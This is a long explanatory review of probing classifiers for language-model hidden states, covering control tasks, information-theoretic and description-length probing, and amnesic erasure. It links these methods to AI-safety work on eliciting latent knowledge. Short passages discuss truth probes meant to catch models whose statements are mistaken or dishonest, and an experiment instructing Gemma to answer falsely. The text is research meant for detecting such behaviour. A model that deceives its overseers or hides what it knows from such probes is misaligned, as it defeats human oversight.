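# Discovering latent knowledge in language models and the probing-classifier tradition

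## Hidden states, probes and four claims about what a model knows

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small statistical model that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger neural network, which stays fixed, to find out what information those numbers carry. With a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a researcher runs sentences through the model, records the numbers, labels each sentence (as singular or plural, for example, or true or false) and checks whether the probe can predict the label from the numbers alone. Computational linguists began using probes around 2016 to study grammar. Since the early 2020s, AI safety researchers have used them for the harder task of finding out what a model knows when its own statements may be mistaken or dishonest.

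### Layers and hidden states

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain the steps in between using the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then updates the vectors through a long series of computations called layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "Orleans" reflects the "New" before it. A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. The prediction depends only on the last layer's vector for the last token. A good model will give "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

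A token's hidden state, or activation, at a given layer is the vector the model computes for it there. The vector usually holds thousands of numbers, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. But researchers can record every number exactly, and can overwrite the numbers to see what the model does next.

### Fitting a linear probe

The word "probe" in this sense goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image classifiers. They attached a separate linear classifier to each layer, trained it to predict the class of the image, and blocked the training signal from flowing back, so that measuring the network did not change it. They compared their probes to thermometers at many different locations. For several classes the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W a table of weights, b a list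 of constants, and softmax a function that turns scores into probabilities. For two classes this reduces to

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum, b is now a single constant, and p is the probability that the label is, for instance, "true". p is above one half when w·h + b is above zero.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and four statements produced the (invented) states below.

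| Statement | h | Label | p before training: w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 | p after training: w = (0, −10), b = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1.5, 0.5) | true | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Penguins have feathers | (0.4, 0.6) | true | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−0.5, 1.0) | false | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Penguins can fly | (0.9, 0.9) | false | 0.60 | 0.18 |

For the top row, the starting weights give 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is 0.88. Training then adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. For one example, the adjustment to w is proportional to (y − p)h, where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. For the feathers statement, y − p is 0.57, so a step of size 1 moves w to (2.23, −0.66) and b to 0.07, which raises p for that statement from 0.43 to 0.64. Many such steps over all four examples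 lead to weights like those in the right-hand column. As Alain and Bengio point out, the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

The fitted w gives the first number zero weight and the second a negative weight, so a larger second number counts as evidence that a statement is false. This w is a direction in the plane, and researchers call it a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it.

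### Scores, and what a test set can miss

Accuracy is the share of examples that land on the correct side of a threshold, here p = 0.5. The starting weights classify two of the four examples correctly. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so it depends only on ranking. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The starting weights rank three of the four true–false pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. In the remaining pair, the true example scores 0.43 and the false one 0.60. Because AUROC involves no threshold, a detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors if its threshold is badly set.

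Neither score means much on the examples used to train the probe. The trained probe classifies all four of those statements correctly, but it gives 0.38 to a fifth, true statement at (1.2, 0.8) and gets it wrong. This danger is much greater with thousands of weights. Alain and Bengio noted that large networks can fit even random labels on images, and that a probe that did the same would measure nothing. Researchers therefore hold some data back from training. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, used 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, with 150,000 for training, 25,000 for development and 25,000 for the final test.

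An in-distribution test uses held-out sentences from the same collection, while an out-of-distribution test uses a different kind of data. Accuracy on the two can differ greatly. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes for truth that scored over 80% on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned a spurious feature, one that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences. A random split cannot expose such a feature, because it correlates with truth in the held-out sentences too.

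### What a good score may show

So suppose a probe does well on a fair test. People have drawn at least four conclusions from such a result, each stronger than the one before:

- The property is decodable: some classifier can recover it from the hidden states.
- The property is easy to read: a simple classifier, usually a linear one, can recover it.
- The model uses the property: its own output depends on that part of the hidden state.
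- The model believes it: the state functions as the model's own view of what is true.

Decodability alone is weak evidence that a model knows something. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, the word vectors of models such as BERT (a widely studied language model from Google) contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. A strong enough probe could then find anything in the vectors that it could find in the text. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to a camera, which hasn't learned to classify images just because a neural network can label its photographs.

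How easily information can be read from a hidden state is more informative, because it depends on the form the information takes there. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside raw computer code for the same picture. The code holds more information, but only the photograph would let someone recognise the lion in time to escape. A clearer example comes from experiments that *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes, on a small language model trained only on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while linear probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The colour can still be worked out from whose stone it is and whose turn it is, but no single weighted sum can combine the two in the way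 required.

A property can also be easy to read and make no difference to the output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on strings of nested brackets like ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the latest one still open. Their probes recovered the nesting depth fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Then they deleted the depth directions from the hidden states, and on those versions accuracy did not drop at all. Cutting the one attention link from a closing bracket back to its partner, by contrast, cost 97 percentage points, and cutting a random link cost about one. (The result is a little less clean than it sounds. Other interventions in the same study suggest that the attention mechanism does draw on depth and distance when it picks out the partner.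 What the deletion rules out is that the model needs those directions where the probe found them.)

A model's use of a state is not enough to make that state a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes truth as the standard of correctness for belief, and knowledge is a belief that is true and especially well supported. Herrmann and Levinstein turn this into four requirements, which a state can meet to varying degrees. The state should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, representing a statement and its negation as opposites and paraphrases as equivalent. It should be uniform across subjects such as cities and numbers, and the model should use it as an agent uses beliefs.

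*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows how a state can pass a test of use and still fall short of this. Tiwari and colleagues told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and broke its hidden states down into thousands of component features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with a truth probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's answer. Deleting features from this overlap flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on the number deleted. Deleting features aligned only with the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. So the model does use the overlapping features. But in a run of 800 statements, deleting them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model's accuracy did not improve. Tiwari and colleagues think the deletion removed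 evidence for "True". That may be right, but the same imbalance would appear if the features only made the model more likely to say "True", whatever the statement.

The four claims do not form a strict hierarchy, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping certain middle-layer states changed the model's count, although probes could recover little about the count from those states. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a model does not use a piece of information. Lee and colleagues want researchers who make any claim of this kind to name the model, layer, property and dataset, and to specify whether the claim is about the presence of information or its use. Few papers in either of the research lines below are that explicit.

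### Two research lines

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces linguistic probing to two 2015 studies of single-word vectors. The method took a stable form from 2016, when several groups applied it to vectors for whole sentences. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, later offered ten probing tasks for simple linguistic features. Researchers probed sentence vectors because these worked well in applications but nobody could tell what was in them. They paid less attention to what a good score proved. Belinkov finds that they used words like "quality" and "readability" without precise definitions, and notes that the early studies largely assumed a model uses what a probe finds. From 2019, critics questioned what probe scores show, for example by using control tasks, which have random labels that a probe can learn only by memorising.

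Early experiments showed that a probe can succeed on information that no model learned to represent. Adi and colleagues tested whether a sentence vector reveals the sentence's length, its words and their order. A probe recovered the order of two words in up to 91% of cases from the vectors of a recurrent network trained to compress and reconstruct sentences. It still reached 70%, where guessing gives 50%, when they used a plain average of the word vectors, which discards order. They explained that some words tend to come before others in natural English. The probe also recovered sentence length from the average, at 45–65% against a baseline of 20%, apparently because the average of many vectors tends to be shorter than the average of a few. Alain and Bengio saw something similar in a network for recognising handwritten digits. Before any training, its random layers cut the probes' error from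 8% to 2%.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) imagines a model that predicts what a security camera will show. If the model correctly predicts the picture after a burglar has tampered with the camera, then in some sense it "knows" about the tampering, even though the picture doesn't reveal it. The paper calls this latent knowledge, and calls the problem of getting a model to report it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Ordinary probing is hard to apply to this problem because it needs labels. Linguists have correct labels for parts of speech, but safety researchers most want answers that people cannot check. A reporter trained on human labels to state what the model knows may instead learn to predict what people would think. One response was contrast-consistent search, which Schouten and Bloem (2025) describe in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*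 as an unsupervised probing method. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic were still comparing it with supervised probes in 2026.

Two groups of researchers, with little overlap, used probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe them as separate, parallel communities, an older one in computational linguistics and a newer one in "mechanistic interpretability", the study of networks' inner workings. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), when the two met, many of the linguists complained that the newcomers were "rediscovering" methods that the older field had already refined. Researchers now widely accept that a decodable feature need not be one the model relies on. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), for example, states this as background.

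It is less clear whether the caution reached the safety researchers in time. By 2021 the linguists had published objections about baselines, probes that memorise, correlation and cause, and datasets that poorly represent the property of interest. If those objections were general, someone who had read them could have predicted how latent-knowledge probes would fail. If they applied mainly to grammar, or if probing for what a model believes creates problems that probing for parts of speech never did, then the later failures were new and researchers had to discover them by trial and error. The question for a history of the two lines of research is which failures were predictable and which were new.

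## Part-of-speech probes and the dispute over control tasks

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Linguists used it as a standard test for probes, and by 2018 probes were scoring around 97% on it. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared recurrent networks trained on several tasks, including translation and predicting the next word, with an untrained network whose weights were random. A probe for 45 tags did nearly as well on the untrained network's hidden states (93.8%) as on the best language model's (about 97%). The difference was large only when they cut the probe's training data to 1%. The probe then scored 94.8% on the trained network and 74.5% on the untrained one, less than the 81.8% they got by giving every word its most frequent tag.

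An untrained network has learned no grammar, so the probe must have predicted the tags some other way. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the random states still contained information about nearby words, and that a probe trained on enough examples could memorise combinations of words and their tags. To check, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words. Probes were more accurate on the untrained network's states than on those of any trained network.

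A random-representation baseline, which compares the trained network with an untrained one, shows what training added to the hidden states. It doesn't directly show how much a probe can do by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe scores well because the hidden states encode grammar or because the probe has just learned the task. To measure what the probe can do by itself, they gave it a second task that no language model could have learned anything about.

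### Building a control task

A control task keeps the sentences, the hidden states and the set of possible labels, and swaps the real labels for random ones. The randomness applies to word types, not to individual occurrences. For each word in the vocabulary, the researcher draws one tag at random, and the word then carries that tag wherever it appears. With the phrases "they run daily" and "a long run", the result might look like this:

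| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| they | pronoun | adjective |
| run (in "they run daily") | verb | determiner |
| daily | adverb | noun |
| a | determiner | noun |
| long | adjective | verb |
| run (in "a long run") | noun | determiner |

The real tag of "run" depends on the sentence, while its control tag is always the same. Hewitt and Liang sampled the control tags in proportion to how often the real ones occur, so both tasks have a similar number of nouns. If the control tag of "run" is determiner, no knowledge of English would help predict it. The probe has to identify the word from its hidden state and memorise its label during training. The memorised label is also correct on the test set, because "run" is still a determiner there. If "jog" appears in the test set but not in the training set, the probe can get its tag right only by chance. Control accuracy is therefore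 limited to the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with high selectivity does well on grammar but badly at memorising, so its success on grammar is more likely to reflect something in the hidden states. Low selectivity means that the probe is flexible enough that it could have scored well even if the hidden states didn't encode the grammar, which isn't evidence that the grammar is missing.

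### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that runs two recurrent layers on top of word vectors that ignore context. Their data came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with hand-made grammatical annotations, and gave them about 40,000 training sentences and 45 tags. They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small neural networks with one or more hidden layers of their own. These are the scores on ELMo's first recurrent layer:

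| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on real tags and by more than 21 points on random ones. The small gain on real tags is not evidence that ELMo encodes more grammar than the linear probe had found. The linear probe also learned many of the random labels, getting 71% of them right.

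Dropout was the most popular way to keep probes simple. It sets a random share of the values to zero during training, which keeps a probe from relying too much on any one of them. It is normally used to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. But a word that appears in both the training and test sets has the same control label in each, so a probe that memorises these labels shows little gap. This is probably why dropout didn't change the MLP's control score. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units worked far better, because so small a layer has little capacity to store thousands of unrelated word–label pairs, and it lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Hewitt and Liang also raised selectivity by using less training data or penalising large weights, but only at some settings.

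In their second, harder task, the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, as "long" depends on "run" in "a long run". In the control version, each word type always attached to itself, always to the first word of the sentence, or always to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control. The one-layer MLP scored 92.3 and 93.0, so its selectivity was negative. Here the MLP's lead of over three points on the real task may well come partly from information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe cannot extract. Hewitt and Liang accept this, and suggest that a researcher might then use an MLP tuned for selectivity.

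### Two layers change places

Several earlier studies had found that part-of-speech probes did slightly better on ELMo's first recurrent layer than on its second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang probed both layers, along with an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input.

| Hidden states | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
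|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, the first layer leads by 0.6 points in accuracy and the second by 5.4 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang explain that the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily tell which word it is looking at, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. More oddly, with the MLP probe, the second layer is slightly less accurate than an untrained network that learned nothing from context. But the MLP gets 95.5% of the random labels right on the untrained network and 88.2% on the second layer, so it has less opportunity to memorise on the second layer and must be getting its accuracy there from something else. Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* cautions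 that the numbers for the two ELMo layers fit the word-identity explanation without confirming it, and that the result "merely reopens the question".

### The information-theoretic objection

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Tiago Pimentel and others, rejects Hewitt and Liang's question as a false dichotomy. It starts from mutual information. Let T be a word's tag and R its hidden state. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to convey the tag, and H(T | R) is the number still needed by someone who already has the hidden state. The mutual information is the saving:

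I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

The paper claims that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. By a basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, no computation on a sentence can increase this information, so the vectors cannot hold more. They also hold no less, provided BERT never gives two sentences identical vectors, because the sentence can then in principle be recovered from them. On this definition of information, looking for syntax in the vectors is pointless, since researchers know before they train a probe that the vectors hold as much as the sentence.

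The same mathematics determines which probe to use. A probe's average cross-entropy equals H(T | R) plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. A probe therefore never overestimates the information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate. Researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex, because learning the task and extracting the information are the same thing.

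The paper also criticises control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it one fixed label, so the task lacks the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. A lookup table with no learned weights would solve it as well as any model could. It is also unclear why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising so many words. As an example of the harm such a probe can do, Hewitt and Liang had reported that their MLP tended to mistake "Systems" for a plural proper noun in company names like "Environmental Systems Co.", apparently by combining clues that a linear probe kept separate. The paper replies that the MLP still made fewer mistakes overall, so switching to the simpler probe would mislead researchers more often.

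In place of control tasks the paper proposes control functions, which leave the labels alone and change the input. A control function c replaces each hidden state with a fixed vector for the word type, identical in every sentence. The gain is then

I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R),

the number of bits that context adds. For English, the best probe on fastText vectors (a standard set of context-free word vectors) left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the tag, and the best probe on BERT left 0.23, for a gain of 0.16 bits out of a total entropy of 3.61. BERT came out ahead in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits.

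A negative gain is impossible in theory, because the hidden state determines the word. The paper attributes it to limited training data, which must be right. But that explanation is a large concession, because if a probe trained on tens of thousands of examples can't extract information that is certainly there, then ease of extraction matters, and mutual information doesn't measure it. The paper recognises the problem and ends by calling for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. It also acknowledges that with perfect probes the gain would measure how much context helps with tagging in the language, and would reveal nothing about BERT.

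Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used the same equations to defend the dichotomy. A probe's cross-entropy is H(T) − I(T; R) plus the KL divergence, so a low loss can come from informative hidden states or from a probe that has fitted the true distribution closely. They also argued that control tasks and control functions are practically equivalent as ways to choose a probe, but their experiments support this only weakly. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French, where 1 is perfect agreement. They call these correlations high because they are similar to those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, but those were also all below 0.18.

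### Random labels and the representation

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. If so, a probe's control accuracy should not depend on the model being probed. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the control task on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random weights. An MLP probe's control accuracy was 69.6% on the trained model and 45.7% on the random one. A linear probe's was 48.8% on the trained model and 35.8% on the random one.

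They had run into the problem while testing a new kind of probe. Instead of attaching a classifier, they put a sequence of trained vectors in front of the input and read the answer from GPT-2's own next-token prediction. This method correctly predicted 94.3% of the real tags with the trained model. It predicted only 13.1% with the random model, barely more than always guessing the most common tag, whereas the MLP still predicted 47.9%. Prompting therefore did best on the random-representation baseline, because it learned the least by itself. But it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. The linear probe did better than the MLP on both controls.

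Hewitt and Liang's own account of ELMo had in fact relied on this dependence, since it assumes that some layers make words easier to identify than others. Selectivity thus mixes the probe's capacity to memorise with how plainly the hidden state shows the word. That does little harm when a researcher compares two probes on the same hidden states. When the comparison is between layers or models, though, a layer loses selectivity merely for keeping its words recognisable, which is hardly a defect. Even the direction of the effect varies. Random labels were easier to learn from the untrained network than from ELMo, and harder to learn from the random GPT-2 than from the trained one. (The untrained network in the ELMo comparison kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which may be the reason.)

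### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, wanted a measure that includes the effort needed to achieve a probe's accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

Suppose there are 1,000 words of text, drawn from 200 word types, and each is a noun or a verb. (The numbers are invented.) Sending the labels one by one takes 1,000 bits. If a simple rule on the hidden states separates nouns from verbs, Alice might spend 30 bits on describing the rule and 50 on correcting the exceptions, for a total of 80. If the labels are random for each word type, no short rule exists. She has to send what amounts to a table with one bit per type, or 200 bits, plus instructions for recognising each type from its hidden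 state. The table makes no errors and the rule makes some, so accuracy favours the random labels and description length favours the real ones. In general,

description length = bits to describe the probe + Σ −log₂ p(correct label),

where the sum runs over all the examples and p is the probability the probe gives.

Voita and Titov estimated this in two ways. The variational code includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and it prunes units that take more bits to send than they save. The online code doesn't send the weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and she and Bob train identical probes on them. She uses her probe to compress the next batch of labels, then they both retrain and repeat the process, so the code is shorter when the probe can learn from fewer examples.

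On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a two-layer MLP scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the variational code took only 163 kilobits for the real tags, compared with 267 for the random ones. The gap was much larger on the first recurrent layer, where the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470. Pruning on that layer left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real task, and 272 and 260 for the random one. The results held across ten probe sizes, while accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random labels in eight of the ten. The second recurrent layer needed 103 kilobits for the real tags, so description length restored the first layer's lead over it.

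Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, objected that description length depends on the prior, the assumption about which weights take few bits to encode, so changing the prior can favour a different probe. They preferred to plot accuracy against complexity and compare whole curves. At the simple end of the curve, the best input for part-of-speech tagging was a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which word it is, which contains no grammatical information. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText beat BERT at every level of one complexity measure. They attributed these results to the task, since a dictionary lookup alone got 86% of English tags right, leaving little for context to explain. When they switched to parsing whole sentences, BERT clearly beat fastText in English, with 0.57 against 0.40 on a score that combines accuracy and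 simplicity.

### Ease of extraction

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) gave the fullest reply to the information-theoretic objection in *Conditional probing*. They agreed that the theorem is true but concluded that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure, because it doesn't depend on whether the information can be used. An encrypted document holds as much information about its topic as the plain text does, but a reader without the key can't use it. Similarly, if every sentence were given a unique serial number, the numbers would have as much mutual information with the sentences' grammar as BERT's representations do.

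Their alternative builds on *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which measures information relative to a family V of probes, such as all linear ones. H_V(T | R) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any probe in V can reach when predicting T from R, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without R. Usable information is the difference, H_V(T) − H_V(T | R). This equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible function, but when V is smaller, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. A language model can therefore add usable information to a sentence by putting what is already there into a form that a simple probe can use.

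Conditional probing applies this to the word-identity problem. One probe gets only the context-free word vector, another gets the word vector and the hidden state, and the difference between their scores measures what the hidden state adds. A layer's result therefore no longer depends on how easily a probe can recover the word from it. The usual method, which subtracts the word vectors' score from the layer's score, gave 0.20 bits for ELMo's first layer and 0.16 for its second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Word identity thus explained about half of the first layer's lead, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected, but the first layer still scored higher, whereas selectivity had suggested that the second was better.

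Pimentel and Cotterell, two of the original critics, moved in the same direction in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They wrote that the earlier analysis had not allowed for limited data, and they replaced its all-knowing observer with one that starts out ignorant and learns from a given number of examples. For such an observer, processing can add information, and information can also make predictions worse. With very few examples, the observer overfit to BERT's long vectors and predicted worse than it would have without BERT. Models of this kind improved its predictions only when it had more data.

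### Open questions

By 2021 both sides agreed that probing should measure how easily information can be extracted from a representation, but they didn't agree on how to measure this. Every measure depends on a choice of probe family, prior or amount of data, and that choice can change which of two representations ranks higher. Hewitt and colleagues treat the probe family as a hypothesis about how a model stores information, and deliberately don't say which family is correct.

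Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, attributed the problem largely to the test sets. They estimated that 97% of the Penn Treebank's part-of-speech test items can be solved by memorising words that have only one label in the training data. That figure looks too high, since Zhang and Bowman reached only 89.9% on the same corpus by giving each word its most frequent tag. When Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed such items from 17 test sets, accuracy fell further for random encoders than for trained ones in 11 of them, even with linear probes. In their view, much of the elaborate methodology compensated for tests that were too easy.

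Researchers still use control tasks and still disagree about when they apply. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), MLP probes for the colour of an object had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in all six models. Probes for random labels did as well or better, so the high accuracy was not evidence that the probes had found colour information. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that its probes need no such control, because they are linear and their test words never occur in training. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels to positions in a model's written reasoning, because a probe could exploit position there. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports negative selectivity throughout training for two properties of sentence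 structure, because random word labels were easier to learn than the real ones.

A probe can be highly selective even if it has learned a real regularity other than the intended one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the target property, a claim Hewitt and Liang did not make. Training a probe on random labels shows whether it could have memorised its answers. The truth probes that failed on negated sentences could have passed this test, because they had learned a pattern in the data other than truth, and random labels have no such pattern.

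## Erasing a property to test whether the model uses it

A probe can pass a control task and still detect a property that the model doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested probes on models that didn't need the property for their task. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, a standard collection, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in this set, so it couldn't help a model choose an answer. They made similar sets in which every subject, or every object, was singular. Then they trained sentence encoders on each restricted set and, for comparison, on an equally large sample of the full collection.

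These are the probe accuracies for one encoder, a recurrent network that averages its hidden states. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on pairs where the property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Memorising words can't explain these scores, because the probe's training and test sets had no target words in common. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors and trained on all of MultiNLI, the tense score for this encoder fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random vectors, the probe scored about as well on an encoder that had never needed tense (63.1%) as on one that might have needed it (63.8%). They saw the same thing in an artificial task where the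 answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, and a probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

So high probe accuracy doesn't mean that the training task required the property. The ordinary encoders could have used tense, but this result doesn't show whether they did. To find out, a researcher has to change the hidden states and see what happens to the output.

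### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a model uses a property, removing it from the hidden states should make the model's predictions worse. Their main experiment, on BERT, went like this:

1. Record the last-layer hidden states of 100,000 tokens, each with a label such as its part of speech.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the label.
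3. Project the probe's direction out of the states, so that this probe can no longer tell the classes apart.
4. Train a new probe on the projected states and project again, until a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Feed the projected states to BERT's word-prediction layer and compare its predictions with the original ones.

Steps 2 to 4 are iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to remove gender from word vectors. (AI safety researchers later ran a similar loop with contrast-consistent search, and erased truth directions from models playing a persona.) A single projection is

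h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w,

which subtracts from h the part that lies along the probe's weights w. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and a probe for nouns and verbs had learned w = (1, 1) and b = 0 from four words, with invented states.

| Word | h | w·h | h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog (noun) | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 0) |
| theory (noun) | (3, −1) | 2 | (2, −2) |
| eat (verb) | (−1, −1) | −2 | (0, 0) |
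| ponder (verb) | (−3, 1) | −2 | (−2, 2) |

For "theory", w·h and w·w are both 2, so the projection subtracts (1, 1) once and leaves (2, −2). The old probe now gives all four words a score of zero. But a new probe with weights (1, −1) gives "theory" 4 and "ponder" −4, so the loop has to continue. Projecting out this second direction sends every word to (0, 0), which erases all the information about the words, not just the grammatical information. BERT's hidden states have 768 numbers, so they can lose more directions before this happens, but INLP often removes hundreds.

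Almost any damage on that scale will hurt a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94% before any erasure. (The words were visible to BERT here, which is why the figure is so high.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
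| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that is decodable but unused. Probes found them with 83–85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet erasing them did no harm. This result applies only to the last layer, and BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers. When BERT had to predict hidden words from context, erasing the boundaries from some middle layers reduced its accuracy.

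Part of speech clearly mattered to BERT's predictions. When the words were hidden, erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to put content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" for "and", which is the kind of error expected from losing part-of-speech information. A second control gave the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. With visible words, accuracy recovered fully after the 12 tags were erased, but only to 74% after dependency relations were erased, so INLP had removed other information along with the dependency relations.

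Elazar and colleagues also report that a property's probe accuracy had no correlation with its importance (p = 0.87). This finding is less solid than it looks because the comparison ignores the random control, even though erasing dependency relations took 738 directions and erasing phrase ends took 22. Subtracting the loss from random removal raises the rank correlation from about zero to 0.58. With only six properties, both estimates are very imprecise.

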